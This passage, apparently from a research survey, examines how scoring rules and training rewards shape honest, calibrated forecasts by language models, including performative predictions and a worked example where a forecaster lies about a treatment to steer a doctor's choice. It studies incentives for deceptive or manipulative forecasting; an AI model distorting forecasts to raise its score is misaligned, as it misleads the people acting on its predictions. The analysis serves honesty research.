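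Runs that hit a step limit are hard to score because nobody learns how they would have ended. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, 20% fail and 20% run out of steps, and half of the unfinished runs would have succeeded with more time. The chance of eventual success is 70%, but if the evaluator counts unfinished runs as failures, reporting 60% gives the best expected score. Raghu and colleagues recognize this bias and treat such scoring as a pessimistic approximation. Switching to another strictly proper rule wouldn't remove the bias.

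### Forecasts that influence what they predict

The theory so far assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This is true in pretraining, because the text already exists, but it may not be true once people act on a model's predictions. For example, a forecast of a bank run can lead customers to withdraw their money.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest in this setting if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest but a different one has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest.

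With two outcomes, we can calculate the distortion. Let x be the forecast probability of an event and y the probability the event has after the announcement, and suppose that y rises by α for each unit increase in x. The expected score is G(x) + G′(x)(y − x), and its slope in x is G″(x)(y − x) + αG′(x). Setting this to zero gives

x − y = α G′(x) / G″(x)

For example, suppose 70% is the only honest forecast and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the real probability by 3 points.

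| Rule | Forecast with the best score | Resulting probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 79.5% | 72.8% | 6.6 points |
| Brier | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points |
| Spherical | 100% | 79% | 21 points |

The forecaster gives up some accuracy because an exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable, which allows a higher score. Log loss limits the exaggeration best of the three rules because it penalizes errors near certainty most heavily. In general, if α is the most the real probability can move per unit change in the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues' bounds imply that the error is at most about 0.22α under the log score and 0.5α under the Brier score. The formula above gives a limit of α for the spherical score.

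For two outcomes, a developer can use specially designed exponential rules to make the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this property must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might predict badly where accuracy matters less. With three outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The smallest error bound that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average error was 0.10.

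The training method may matter more than the rule. Ordinary gradient training compares a forecast with the outcome that followed and adjusts the forecast as if it had no effect on that outcome. In the example above, this would move the forecast towards 70% under all three rules. Reinforcement learning can reward a forecast for its effect on the outcome, which can lead to the distorted forecasts in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues argue for this distinction but do not prove it for training on sampled outcomes. They also warn that a developer who selects among training methods by their total score could reintroduce the incentive to distort forecasts.

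*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules for two outcomes that discourages manipulation. Other remedies change what forecasters report or how they compete. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers a forecaster who predicts how many people will catch Covid-19. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing and so to few cases, there may be no correct forecast. But separate forecasts of cases with and without distancing can both be correct.

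Even then, ordinary proper rules can reward lies. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A works for only 5% of patients, the doctor chooses B, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The false forecast is never tested because the doctor doesn't use A. The log and spherical scores also reward this lie.

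*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a competition in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards the more predictable treatment, because that helps both forecasters equally. Boeken and colleagues describe another solution, in which the forecaster's reward depends on how well the decision turns out, plus a suitably scaled proper score. Damani and colleagues' reward has a similar form, but the first part depends on whether the answer is right.

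### The case that later training decides

Many of these results support the view that a model's honesty depends on later training and what it rewards, whatever the pretraining loss. Damani and colleagues started from the same base model each time and cut its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 by adding one term to the reward.

Xie and colleagues make a similar case for fine-tuning with log loss, which restored calibration in a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning also raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. For maths and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers. Training on the original worked solutions to school maths problems would have reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. Xie and colleagues attribute the better calibration to maximum likelihood. But Błasiok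 and colleagues' result on simple adjustments covers every strictly proper loss, so Brier loss might have worked as well.

Pretraining could still affect how much information a model contains about its own mistakes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3-8B, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Before further training, the confidence the model stated in words had an AUROC of only 0.59. The information was already in the network, and the further training taught the model to express it. No experiment has tested whether pretraining with a bounded scoring rule would change how much of this information a network contains.

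Calibrated confidence also doesn't stop a model from asserting things it doubts. Damani and colleagues' model still names its best guess when it states a confidence of 20%. For comparison, they trained a version that earned 1 point for a right answer, half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. This version scores best by answering only when it has at least an even chance of being right, which is closer to asserting only what it believes. But the reward doesn't depend on how far that chance is from one half, so it gives the model no reason to learn exact probabilities. When they told this version never to decline and asked for its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with squared error.
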